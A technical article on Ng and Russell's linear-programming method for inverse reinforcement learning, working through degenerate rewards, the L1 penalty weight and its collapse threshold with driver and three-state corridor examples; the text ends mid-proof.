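# Degenerate rewards and the choice of penalty weight in linear-programming inverse reinforcement learning

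## Inverse reinforcement learning as a linear program

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behavior. The inferred goal takes the form of a reward function, which scores how desirable each situation is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible.

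Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes his formulation, in which the task is to find the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior over time, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its surroundings. According to the LessWrong entry on the subject, Russell was motivated partly by the fact that humans and animals have no reward function that anyone can look up. He also thought that a machine learning a task from a demonstrator might benefit from learning the demonstrator's reward function in the process.

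*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents three algorithms for the problem. The simplest applies when the set of states is finite and the agent's behavior is fully known. It is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and fast, reliable solvers exist for such programs. A penalty weight λ controls how much reward the solution contains, and if λ is too large, the solution assigns zero reward to every state.

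### From a policy to a set of inequalities

A Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, has N states and k actions. Each action a has a transition matrix P_a, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that taking a in state i leads to state j, so every row sums to 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The reward R is a vector of N numbers, where R_i is the reward for state i. A policy picks one action in every state, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy forever.

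Driving is the usual example of inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a self-driving car that has to merge onto a congested freeway and needs a model of what the drivers already there care about. A smaller example is enough to show the algebra. A road has a slow lane and a fast lane, and at every step a driver can choose which lane to be in next. The driver always chooses the fast lane, and the task is to infer the driver's reward from that behavior.

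The method assumes that the observed policy, called the expert policy, is optimal. The expert may take different actions in different states, but we can relabel the actions in each state so that a1 is always the expert's action. For the driver, a1 is "take the fast lane" and a2 is "take the slow lane".

The derivation starts from the value V of the expert policy. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever a1 leads:

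V = R + γ P_a1 V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, and its entry in row i and column j is the discounted number of visits to state j that an agent can expect after starting in state i. So the formula multiplies each state's reward by how often, and how soon, the expert gets there.

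Now suppose the agent deviates once. In state i it takes some other action a, and from the next step on it returns to the expert policy. Writing P_a(i) for row i of P_a, the deviation is worth R_i + γP_a(i)V, while staying with the expert is worth R_i + γP_a1(i)V. By Bellman's optimality condition, a policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step deviation is an improvement in any state. The reward R_i appears on both sides, because the agent collects it whichever action it takes, and it cancels; Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out this step explicitly. The positive factor γ cancels too. What remains is P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, row by row, and substituting the formula for V gives the optimality constraints:

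(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1.

There are N(k − 1) of these inequalities. The matrix multiplying R, D_a = (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹, depends only on the known environment and policy, and the constraints can be written as D_a R ≥ 0. They are linear in R, as the method's linear program requires.

In the driver example, the fast lane is worth R_fast/(1 − γ), since the driver stays there forever. The slow lane is worth R_slow + γR_fast/(1 − γ), since the driver spends one step there and then moves to the fast lane. The difference is R_fast − R_slow, so the constraint in both states is R_fast ≥ R_slow.

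If all the inequalities are strict, the expert policy is the only optimal one, because an optimal policy must choose a highest-value action in each state and only a1 qualifies. If one of them is an equality, the agent can switch to the tied action without losing value, so a second policy is also optimal. Fischer mistakenly claims uniqueness for the weak inequality, which the all-zero reward satisfies even though it makes every policy optimal.

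### Why so many rewards fit

The all-zero reward satisfies the constraints for any environment and any expert behavior, because D_a times zero is zero. Every policy is optimal under this reward. The same holds for every constant reward. If every state has reward c, then every state has value c/(1 − γ), so all actions are equally good.

Rewards that do carry information come in large families as well. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves every inequality intact; Martin, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives R and 5R as his example. So does adding the same constant to every state, and so does adding together two rewards that each satisfy the constraints. Here are six rewards for the driver, worked out by hand, all of which make "always take the fast lane" optimal:

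| R_slow | R_fast | R_fast − R_slow | The driver this reward describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | enjoys the fast lane |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | dislikes the slow lane |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | enjoys both, the fast lane more |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | enjoys the fast lane ten times as much |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | is equally happy in either lane |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | cares about nothing |

The last two rewards are degenerate, meaning that they satisfy the optimality constraints without making the expert's action strictly better than the alternative. In larger problems, a reward can be degenerate in some states and informative in others.

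*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) uses a formula that gives all the rewards for which the expert policy is optimal, when rewards may depend on the action as well as the state. The formula starts from any assignment of values V to the states. The reward for the expert's action in each state is that state's value minus the discounted expected value of the next state. The reward for any other action is calculated the same way, using that action's transition probabilities, and then reduced by a penalty of zero or more. If rewards depend only on the state, each V still corresponds to exactly one reward, R = (I − γP_a1)V, where a1 is the expert's action, but V must satisfy P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every other action a.

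Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing the ambiguity, and attribute it partly to the small number of demonstrations a learner usually has. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the observation to Russell's 1998 paper and add that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. The derivation above supports their claim. It assumes that the expert's action is known in every state and that the transition probabilities are exact, but it still allows any reward for the driver with R_fast ≥ R_slow, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

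Requiring strict inequalities, so that the expert policy is the only optimal one, excludes zero and constant rewards. But as Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in a walk-through of the 2000 paper, it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a reward of one millionth for driving in the fast lane could satisfy the inequalities. Linear programs also need weak inequalities, because with strict ones the best solution may lie on a boundary that the constraints exclude.

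Some later work, including Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli's *Offline Inverse RL*, estimates the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert and postpones choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this approach to several imperfect demonstrators. Ng and Russell wanted a single reward, so they needed a criterion for choosing among the compatible ones.

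### Ng and Russell's program

Their criterion has two terms. At each state, the margin is the value of the expert's action minus the value of the best other action. The total margin F(R) is the sum of the margins over all states. From it the program subtracts λ times the L1 norm of the reward, ‖R‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In full, and in the notation above, with D_a(i) for row i of D_a:

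```
maximize     F(R) − λ‖R‖₁,
             where F(R) = sum over states i of  min over a ≠ a1 of  D_a(i) R

subject to   D_a R ≥ 0          for every a ≠ a1
             |R_i| ≤ R_max      for every state i
```

The program takes the minimum over actions because the best alternative is the one closest in value to the expert's action. Measured in discounted value, the gap between two actions is γ times D_a(i)R. Fischer and Cevher (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the margin this way but omit γ from the program. Dropping this positive constant doesn't change how rewards rank by margin, but it changes the scale of the penalty, which matters when comparing values of λ. A weight of λ in the printed program corresponds to γλ in a version that keeps γ.

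The optimality constraints ensure that the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered reward. They also guarantee that every margin is at least zero, so a large margin in one state cannot offset a negative margin in another.

The margin term favors rewards under which deviating from the expert's policy loses a lot of value. Ng and Russell describe the aim in their abstract as a reward that "maximally differentiates the observed policy from other, sub-optimal policies". The margin term works against the all-zero reward, which, like every constant reward, has a total margin of zero. Any compatible reward that separates the expert's action from the alternatives in even one state has a positive total. When λ is zero, the all-zero reward is therefore not optimal if such a reward exists.

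Multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its total margin by ten, as the driver's reward shows between the first and fourth rows of the table. Without the reward bound R_max, the margins could therefore grow without limit. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that the size of the bound doesn't affect which states receive a nonzero reward, so a user can pick any positive number. Changing the bound only rescales the solution. If R solves the program for a bound of 1, then 10R solves it for a bound of 10.

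The remaining term is the penalty, which expresses a preference for simple rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* compares it to regularization in supervised learning, where a penalty on large parameters keeps a model from becoming too complex, and explains that the L1 norm encourages rewards that are nonzero in only a few states. Each unit of reward adds λ to the penalty, whichever state it is in, so a state whose reward contributes little to the margins tends to get exactly zero. For example, the reward of a state that no action leads to affects no margin, so the program has no basis for setting it when λ is zero, but any positive λ sets it to zero. The penalty also determines the baseline, which behavior leaves open. The third reward in the driver's table has the same margins as the first but seven times its L1 norm, so the penalty favors the first.

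The L1 penalty favors the all-zero reward rather than eliminating it. The zero vector has the smallest L1 norm, so it minimizes the penalty, and a large enough λ makes it the solution of the whole program.

This objective does not follow from the theory of optimal behavior. Ng and Russell call their criteria "natural heuristics", and *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the margin and the sparseness as choices that earlier work made to get a unique solution. The solution may still not be unique, since a linear program can have ties at particular values of λ. The constraints are better justified, because they follow from the assumption that the expert is optimal. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, places them within inverse optimization, the general task of inferring an objective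 from decisions that are optimal or nearly so, where many objectives likewise explain the same decisions.

### Making the program linear

The program's constraints are linear, but its objective is not yet linear because it contains a minimum and absolute values. An extra variable can replace each of these terms, and maximizing the objective makes that variable take the right value.

To handle the minimum, we introduce one new variable y_i per state, require y_i ≤ D_a(i)R for every action a other than a1, and replace the margin in the objective with y_i. The constraints keep y_i at or below the smallest action gap in its state. Since the program maximizes the sum of the y_i, each y_i equals that smallest gap, which is the margin, at the solution. This would not work if the program minimized the margins, because the y_i would then decrease without limit and no longer equal them.

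The absolute values need a number u_i per state with u_i ≥ R_i and u_i ≥ −R_i, which together mean u_i ≥ |R_i|. The objective subtracts λ times the sum of the u_i, so for any positive λ each u_i falls until it equals |R_i|. (When λ is zero the u_i may float above |R_i|, but then they have no effect on the objective.) The reward bound becomes u_i ≤ R_max. The result is a linear program in 3N variables:

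```
maximize     sum of y_i  −  λ × sum of u_i

subject to   y_i ≤ D_a(i) R      for every state i and every a ≠ a1
             D_a(i) R ≥ 0        for every state i and every a ≠ a1
             −u_i ≤ R_i ≤ u_i    for every state i
             u_i ≤ R_max         for every state i
```

Requiring y_i ≥ 0 in every state makes the second line redundant, because each gap is at least y_i and therefore at least zero. This replaces N(k − 1) inequalities with N.

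Zhu and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper partly because earlier descriptions leave out the solver, and the psychologists and neuroscientists who might use the method are seldom experts in optimization. They introduce the variable for the minimum by hand (with the opposite sign, since they minimize) and leave the absolute values to CVXPY, a Python library that accepts the L1 norm as written and converts it. Their code for stating and solving the program is about thirty lines long. It took 1.65 seconds on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions, which means 256 states and 1,024 optimality constraints. The user supplies the transition matrices, the discount factor, R_max and λ.

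## A three-state corridor: which degenerate rewards each part of the program removes

A corridor with three states and two actions makes the program small enough to work through by hand. State 1 is at the left end, state 2 is in the middle and state 3 is at the right end. The two actions move the agent one state left or right, except that moving left in state 1 or right in state 3 leaves the agent in place. The expert always moves right. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and all the figures for the corridor are hand calculations.

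### The corridor's margins

Once in state 3, the expert collects R3 at every step, so that state is worth R3/(1 − 0.5), or 2R3. The other two values follow by working backwards:

```
V3 = 2R3
V2 = R2 + 0.5 V3  =  R2 + R3
V1 = R1 + 0.5 V2  =  R1 + 0.5R2 + 0.5R3
```

The margin in each state is the value of the state that moving right leads to, minus the value of the state that moving left leads to:

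```
state 1:   V2 − V1  =  −R1 + 0.5R2 + 0.5R3
state 2:   V3 − V1  =  −R1 − 0.5R2 + 1.5R3
state 3:   V3 − V2  =  −R2 + R3
total:     F(R)     =  −2R1 − R2 + 3R3
```

The reward of state 3 raises all three margins, because the expert ends up there from every starting state. The reward of state 1 lowers the margins in states 1 and 2, where moving left leads to state 1. It does not affect the margin in state 3, because an agent that steps left from there and then resumes the expert policy never reaches state 1.

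The margin in state 2 is always the sum of the other two, since V3 − V1 = (V3 − V2) + (V2 − V1). All three optimality constraints therefore hold exactly when R3 is at least R2 and R1 is at most the average of R2 and R3. A reward can violate these constraints even if its margins have a positive total. For example, the reward (−1, 1, 0) has margins of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which add up to 1, but the constraints exclude it because an agent with this reward would do better to leave state 3 for state 2.

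The constraints allow all six of the following rewards. The score is the program's objective, F(R) − λ‖R‖₁.

| Reward (R1, R2, R3) | Margins in states 1, 2, 3 | Total | L1 norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | −3λ |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2λ |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 − λ |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 − 4λ |
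| (0, 0, 10) | 5, 15, 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 − 10λ |

The rewards (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are degenerate. The first two make every policy optimal, and the third leaves a tie in state 3, where an agent can step left into state 2 and come back without losing any reward. The rewards (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 10) all make the expert's action strictly better in every state. They describe the same preferences, since they differ only by a positive scale factor or an added constant.

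Amin and Singh (2016) draw a similar distinction in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call two rewards behaviorally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, and they prove that rescaling or shifting a reward gives an equivalent one. They call both this ambiguity and the ambiguity due to constant rewards representational, and argue that no observation can remove it. Their other category, experimental ambiguity, covers rewards that are consistent with the expert's behavior in one environment but would lead to different behavior in another.

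The rewards (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) are an example of experimental ambiguity. Suppose we rebuild the corridor so that an agent can never leave state 2 or state 3. From state 1 it can either enter state 2 or take a gamble that leads to state 3 half of the time and otherwise leaves it in state 1. An agent with reward (0, 1, 1) enters state 2 at once, while an agent with reward (0, 0, 1) gambles, so one observed choice tells them apart. Ng and Russell's program uses the expert's behavior in a single environment, so the choice between the two rewards has to come from its objective.

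### Zero and constant rewards

A constant reward has a total margin of zero in any environment. In the corridor, constant rewards are the only compatible rewards with a total margin of zero. Such a reward must have all three margins at zero, so the three states must have equal values, which happens only when the reward is constant.

When λ is 0, every constant reward, including the all-zero one, scores 0, and the informative reward (0, 0, 1) scores 3, so the margin term alone rules out the constant rewards. When λ is 0.1, (1, 1, 1) drops to −0.3 and (0, 0, 1) to 2.9, while the all-zero reward still scores 0. The penalty can only help the all-zero reward, because it lowers the score of every other reward. Once λ passes 3, the all-zero reward scores higher than (0, 0, 1).

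Without the margin term, the program would minimize λ‖R‖₁ over the compatible rewards, and its solution would be (0, 0, 0) for every positive λ. If we also remove the penalty, all compatible rewards are equally optimal, and as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* points out, a solver may return a constant reward because of how it breaks ties.

Several descriptions of the method present the penalty as removing degenerate rewards, or don't separate its role from the margin's. Martin lists regularization under "Heuristics to get rid of degenerate solutions". Elsewhere in the lecture, he offers sparse solutions as one answer to the problem that a constant reward explains any policy, although the sparsest reward is zero in every state. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that R = 0 is a solution, then proposes the L1 penalty and the sum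 of margins together as a remedy for ambiguity. Dong writes that Ng and Russell, among others, resolve degeneracy "through margins and priors". If the prior here is the L1 penalty, it corresponds to a belief that each state's reward is probably close to zero, which makes the all-zero reward more plausible.

Part of the confusion comes from two senses of the word "degeneracy". *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses it in the abstract to mean that a large set of rewards fits the observed policy. The penalty reduces degeneracy in that sense by ranking rewards that the margins leave tied, but it does not help with degeneracy in the narrower sense of a reward that explains nothing.

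"Regularization" also has two meanings here. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rule out constant rewards by regularizing the learner's policy. One such regularizer is entropy, which gives the agent a bonus for randomness in its choices. Under a constant reward, an agent with this bonus would move left and right equally often in the corridor, so a constant reward can't explain an expert who always moves right. Martin lists both entropy regularization and sparse solutions as remedies for ambiguity, but an L1 penalty on the reward favors the all-zero reward, which is constant.

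Other sources give more modest reasons for using the penalty. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) introduce the L1 term only because a user "may want a sparse R". *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) recommends an L1 term because it reduces the number of samples needed, produces simple cost functions and keeps the program linear. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also uses the L1 norm, but relies on constraints derived from strict optimality to avoid R = 0.

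Some later methods replace the total margin with another measure of how much better the expert does. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest choosing the compatible reward that maximizes the gap between the expert's return and that of a worse policy, such as one that picks actions at random. Summed over the corridor's three possible starting states, the expert's return is R1 + 1.5R2 + 3.5R3. The random agent, which visits all three states equally often, gets 2R1 + 2R2 + 2R3. The difference is −R1 − 0.5R2 + 1.5R3, which is half of F(R). The two criteria therefore rank rewards identically in this example, and both give zero and constant rewards a score of zero without any penalty.

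Excluding the all-zero reward still assumes that the expert has preferences. An agent that cares about nothing may walk right forever, just like an agent with reward (0, 0, 1). Amin and Singh show that the all-zero reward remains compatible after any number of experiments, so an algorithm guaranteed to recognize indifferent agents would misjudge some agents with real preferences. Their definition of success lets an algorithm output anything when the true reward is constant. Ng and Russell's margin term likewise favors rewards that express a preference, at the risk of misjudging indifferent agents.

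### Scale and baseline

Without the reward bound R_max, the program has no sensible solution in the corridor. The reward (0, 0, t) scores (3 − λ)t. If λ is below 3, the score grows without limit as t grows. If λ is above 3, no reward scores above zero and the solution is the all-zero reward. At exactly 3, every nonnegative t gives the same score. No λ makes a finite positive t the unique optimum, because the penalty and the total margin both grow in proportion to the reward. A squared penalty would, since 3t − λt² peaks at t = 3/(2λ), but it would make the program quadratic.

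The L1 penalty lowers the reward's norm whenever it sets an entry to zero, and in that sense it controls the reward's magnitude, as Vaidyanath says. But it doesn't shrink the reward as a whole. If a solution scores above zero, at least one entry must equal R_max or −R_max, because otherwise multiplying the whole reward by a number slightly above 1 would raise the score.

The reward needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. The Brown slides give the bound as R(s) ≤ R_max, without the absolute value, which would not be enough in the corridor. The reward (−t, 0, 0) has margins of t, t and 0, so it scores (2 − λ)t. For any λ below 2, the program could increase this score without limit by lowering the reward of state 1. The lower bound doesn't have to be −R_max. Zhu and colleagues suggest zero when the user already knows that the rewards are nonnegative.

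In the corridor, the penalty determines the reward's baseline, as it did between the first and third rewards in the driver's table. The rewards (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (−1, −1, 0) differ only by a constant, so they have identical margins, but their norms are 1, 4 and 2. Any positive λ therefore gives (0, 0, 1) the highest objective value of the three.

Shifting a reward to minimize its L1 norm gives it a median entry of zero. Amin and Singh instead compare rewards after shifting each one so that its lowest entry is 0 and rescaling it so that its highest is 1. Both conventions leave (0, 0, 1) unchanged, but only Amin and Singh's leaves (0, 1, 1) unchanged. Under the L1 penalty, (−1, 0, 0) scores better than (0, 1, 1) because it has the same margins and half the norm.

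When the number of states is even, the penalty may not fix the baseline. In the earlier two-lane driver example, a reward of 1 for the fast lane and 0 for the slow lane has the same margins and norm as a reward of 0 for the fast lane and −1 for the slow lane. The penalty therefore cannot distinguish a driver who enjoys the fast lane from one who dislikes the slow lane, whatever the value of λ.

When λ is zero, the bound sets the baseline. The solution spans the full range from −R_max to R_max, because a reward that used less of it could be shifted and stretched to enlarge its margins. The baseline is therefore halfway between the best state and the worst one, which reflects the shape of the bound more than the expert's behavior.

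### A tie in a single state

The reward (0, 1, 1) is harder to exclude than a constant, because its total margin is positive. The optimality constraints allow a margin of zero, and the objective adds the margins up without checking any of them separately. Compare (0, 1, 1) with (0.4, 0.5, 1.1):

| Reward | Margins in states 1, 2, 3 | Total | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
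| (0.4, 0.5, 1.1) | 0.4, 1, 0.6 | 2 | 2 |

Both rewards score 2 − 2λ, so they tie at every λ. But the expert policy is the only optimal policy under (0.4, 0.5, 1.1) and one of several under (0, 1, 1). The total in the corridor is twice the sum of the margins in states 1 and 3, so a larger margin in state 1 can fully offset a smaller one in state 3, even if the margin in state 3 falls to zero.

A tie in one state can greatly lower the value of the learned policy. Arora and Doshi warn that two policies that differ in only one state may perform very differently, because the right action there may be crucial to the task. They recommend measuring the error of inverse reinforcement learning by how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward. Suppose the expert's true reward is (0, 0, 1) and a learner trains on (0, 1, 1) instead. Because of the tie, the learner may choose to move left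 in state 3, and it then alternates between states 2 and 3 forever. Under the true reward, its value from state 3 is 4/3, compared with 2 for the expert. It loses a third of the expert's value from the other two states as well.

Skalse (2025) observes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward used for imitation doesn't have to match the expert's real preferences as long as it helps the learner imitate. The wrong scale or baseline is harmless by that standard, but a tie can make the learner behave differently from the expert.

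In the corridor, the program never returns (0, 1, 1). Lowering the reward of state 2 from 1 to 0 raises the total by 1 and reduces the norm by 1, so (0, 0, 1) scores higher at every λ. This follows from how the corridor's states connect, and in other small problems the solution does contain a tie. Maximizing a gap in returns carries the same risk. If the expert is compared with a policy that always moves left, its advantage summed over the three starting states is 2.5(R3 − R1). This formula does not include the reward of state 2, so (0, 1, 1) scores the same as (0, 0, 1).

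Excluding ties requires a separate condition on each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which selects its reward by a gap in returns, also proposes a penalty that favors a positive gap in any state with an available action that no demonstrator takes. The corridor's expert never moves left in state 3, so requiring a positive gap there would exclude (0, 1, 1).

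## Raising the penalty weight in the corridor until the reward is zero

With a reward bound of 1, we can solve the corridor by hand for every λ. The total margin is −2R1 − R2 + 3R3, so the objective splits into a separate part for each state:

```
state 1:   −2R1 − λ|R1|
state 2:    −R2 − λ|R2|
state 3:    3R3 − λ|R3|
```

We can maximize each part separately, then check whether the result satisfies the optimality constraints. In state 3, each unit of positive reward adds 3 to the total margin and λ to the penalty. The gain exceeds the penalty when λ is below 3, so R3 takes its maximum value of 1; when λ is above 3, R3 is 0. In state 1, each unit of negative reward adds 2 to the total margin, so R1 is −1 when λ is below 2 and 0 when λ is above 2. In state 2, each unit of negative reward adds 1, so R2 changes from −1 to 0 when λ passes 1.

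| λ | Solution (R1, R2, R3) | Margins in states 1, 2, 3 | Total margin | L1 norm | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 − 3λ |
| 1 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.5, 2.5, 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 − 2λ |
| 2 to 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 − λ |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No margin in the table is negative, so all four rewards satisfy the optimality constraints. Leaving those constraints out of the calculation therefore did not change the answer. For every λ below 3, the margins are strictly positive, so the expert policy is the only optimal one, while for λ above 3 every policy is optimal.

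### The optimal value is continuous and the reward is not

The formulas in the last column agree where the rows meet. The first and second both give 3 at λ = 1, the second and third both give 1 at λ = 2, and the optimal value reaches 0 at λ = 3 and stays there. The reward, however, changes abruptly, with R2 jumping from −1 to 0 as λ passes 1. Values of R2 between −1 and 0 are optimal only at λ = 1, where every reward (−1, t, 1) with t between −1 and 0 scores 3.

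The same thing happens at the other two jumps. At λ = 3, each unit of R3 adds as much margin as penalty, so every reward (0, 0, c) with c from 0 to 1 scores zero and is optimal. Which one a solver returns depends on its algorithm, so the size of that reward has no meaning.

For a fixed reward R, the score F(R) − λ‖R‖₁ is a straight line in λ with slope −‖R‖₁. The optimal value at each λ is the maximum of these lines, so it is continuous, although its slope can change. Between these changes, the slope is minus the norm of the optimal solution, which is why the slopes in the corridor are −3, −2, −1 and 0. This is a general property of parametric linear programs, whose objective depends on an adjustable number. *Graph Clustering in All Parameter Regimes* (2019) describes their optimal value as piecewise linear, with breakpoints where the optimal solution changes. In the worst case, the number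 of breakpoints can grow exponentially with the size of the program, but the corridor has only three.

The jumps also come from linearity. The penalty weight λ appears only in the program's objective, so the region of allowed solutions is the same for every λ. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of that region, and there are finitely many corners. As λ rises, one corner stays optimal until another gives a higher objective value, and the solution jumps to that corner.

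Readers who know L1 penalties from statistics may expect the reward to decline gradually instead, as coefficients can in the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. *Piecewise linear regularized solution paths* (Rosset and Zhu, 2007) explains why lasso coefficients follow straight line segments as λ changes. For example, the value of r that minimizes (1 − r)² + λ|r| is 1 − λ/2 for λ between 0 and 2, so it falls steadily from 1 to zero.

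A nonzero lasso coefficient is optimal where the absolute slope of the squared error equals λ. That slope changes with the coefficient, so raising λ slightly changes the coefficient slightly. The slope of the corridor's total margin with respect to R3 is 3 at every value of R3, so R3 goes to its bound when λ is below 3 and to zero when λ is above 3. The Gradient's comparison of the penalty with regularization in supervised learning is therefore right about sparseness, but it could mislead a reader about how the reward gets smaller.

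Stepwise paths occur elsewhere in statistics. *Structure and Algorithm for Path of Solutions* (2020) proves that the solutions to a class of fused-lasso problems, which penalize differences between neighboring variables, are piecewise constant in λ.

### The collapse threshold as a ratio

In the corridor, the reward becomes zero when λ exceeds 3. Every problem has such a collapse threshold λ₀, above which the all-zero reward is the only solution, and a scaling argument gives its value.

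The total margin and the L1 norm both grow in proportion to the reward, so multiplying a compatible reward by a positive number t multiplies its score F(R) − λ‖R‖₁ by t. To maximize the score, we therefore scale a compatible reward up until its largest entry in absolute value reaches R_max if its score is positive, and down to zero if its score is negative.

Only the sign of the score matters for this choice, and the sign doesn't depend on the reward's scale. The score is positive exactly when F(R)/‖R‖₁ is greater than λ. This ratio is the total margin per unit of reward, and the collapse threshold is the largest value it can take:

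```
λ₀  =  max  F(R) / ‖R‖₁     over all R ≠ 0 with D_a R ≥ 0 for every a ≠ a1
```

The maximum exists because F is continuous and we can restrict the search to rewards with norm 1, which form a closed and bounded set.

If λ is below λ₀, a reward that attains the largest ratio has a positive score. The optimal value is therefore positive, and every solution has at least one entry equal to R_max or −R_max. If λ is above λ₀, every nonzero compatible reward has a negative score, so the all-zero reward is the only solution. If λ equals λ₀, the all-zero reward ties with every reward that attains the largest ratio, at any scale the bound allows.

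In the corridor, the ratio is (−2R1 − R2 + 3R3) divided by |R1| + |R2| + |R3|. The numerator is at most 2|R1| + |R2| + 3|R3|, so the ratio is at most an average of 2, 1 and 3 weighted by |R1|, |R2| and |R3|. That average reaches 3 only when R1 and R2 are both zero, so λ₀ = 3, and only positive multiples of (0, 0, 1) attain it. Zhu and colleagues calculate a threshold from the subdifferential of the margin term (its slopes at the all-zero reward), and their formula also gives 3.

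Fischer reports, without a proof or a value for λ₀, Ng and Russell's statement that the optimal reward is bounded away from zero when λ is below λ₀ and is zero when λ is above it. The scaling argument proves this and gives the bound, showing that the norm of the solution is at least R_max for every λ below λ₀. Fischer also repeats the recommendation to set λ just below λ₀, on the grounds that this gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. In the corridor, this choice gives the reward (0, 0, 1), as does any other λ between 2 and 3.

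The reward bound R_max does not appear in the formula for λ₀, so changing R_max does not move the threshold. Constant rewards have a ratio of zero, so λ₀ is never negative. It equals zero when no compatible reward has a positive margin in any state, for example because all actions have the same effects. The all-zero reward is then a solution for every λ.

We can also calculate λ₀ with a single linear program. Since scale doesn't affect the ratio, we can drop R_max and maximize F(R) over the compatible rewards with an L1 norm of at most 1. The optimal value is λ₀, and if it is positive, the solution is a reward that attains it. In the corridor, the solution has one unit of reward, all on state 3, where it adds 3 to the total margin. Zhu and colleagues search for the threshold by bisection instead.

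The discount factor does affect the threshold. Repeating the corridor's calculation with an unspecified γ gives

F(R) = −2R1 − 2γR2 + 2(1 + γ)R3.

The same three rewards then appear in the same order, and they satisfy the optimality constraints for every γ between 0 and 1. The jumps come at λ = 2γ, 2 and 2 + 2γ. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves them from 1, 2 and 3 to 1.8, 2 and 3.8. A penalty weight of 3.5 therefore gives the all-zero reward when γ is 0.5 and (0, 0, 1) when γ is 0.9, although the expert behaves identically. A value of λ that worked in one problem doesn't help us choose one for another unless we know the threshold at which the reward becomes zero in each.

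### Finding the best ratio step by step

Maximizing a ratio is a fractional programming problem. *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method* (Chen, Zheng and Xia, 2025) reviews the classical method for minimizing a ratio, which replaces the ratio with a difference. Adapted to maximization, the method is to maximize F(R) − λ‖R‖₁ for a fixed λ and find the λ at which the maximum equals zero, which is the largest ratio. This objective is exactly Ng and Russell's, with the penalty weight as the unknown ratio.

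The theory requires a positive denominator, which excludes the all-zero reward. If we exclude it in the corridor by requiring the reward's largest absolute entry to be exactly 1, the optimal value keeps falling along the line 3 − λ after λ passes 3, and it crosses zero only once. Ng and Russell's program allows the all-zero reward, so its optimal value stays at zero once λ reaches 3.

Dinkelbach's method, published in 1967, finds the crossing by alternately solving the program for the current λ and setting λ to the ratio F(R)/‖R‖₁ of the solution. In the corridor, the method starts at λ = 0, where the solution is (−1, −1, 1), with a ratio of 6/3 = 2. At λ = 2 there is a tie, and a solver might return (−1, 0, 1), with a ratio of 5/2 = 2.5. At λ = 2.5 the solution is (0, 0, 1), with a ratio of 3. At λ = 3 the optimal value is zero, and the method stops.

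Here λ approaches the threshold from below, so every step before the last produces a nonzero reward. The last nonzero reward in the corridor, (0, 0, 1), also attains the threshold. Chen and colleagues are mainly interested in faster versions of the method for problems whose optimal value is a smooth curve. The corridor's optimal value has three sloping segments and a flat one, so the original method needs only a few steps.

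### What shrinks as the weight rises

The table for the corridor shows the norm falling from 3 to 0 and the total margin from 6 to 0. Neither can ever rise with λ, in any problem. To prove it, take two penalty weights λ < μ, let R be a solution for λ and let S be a solution for μ. Each reward scores at least as well as the other under its own weight:

```
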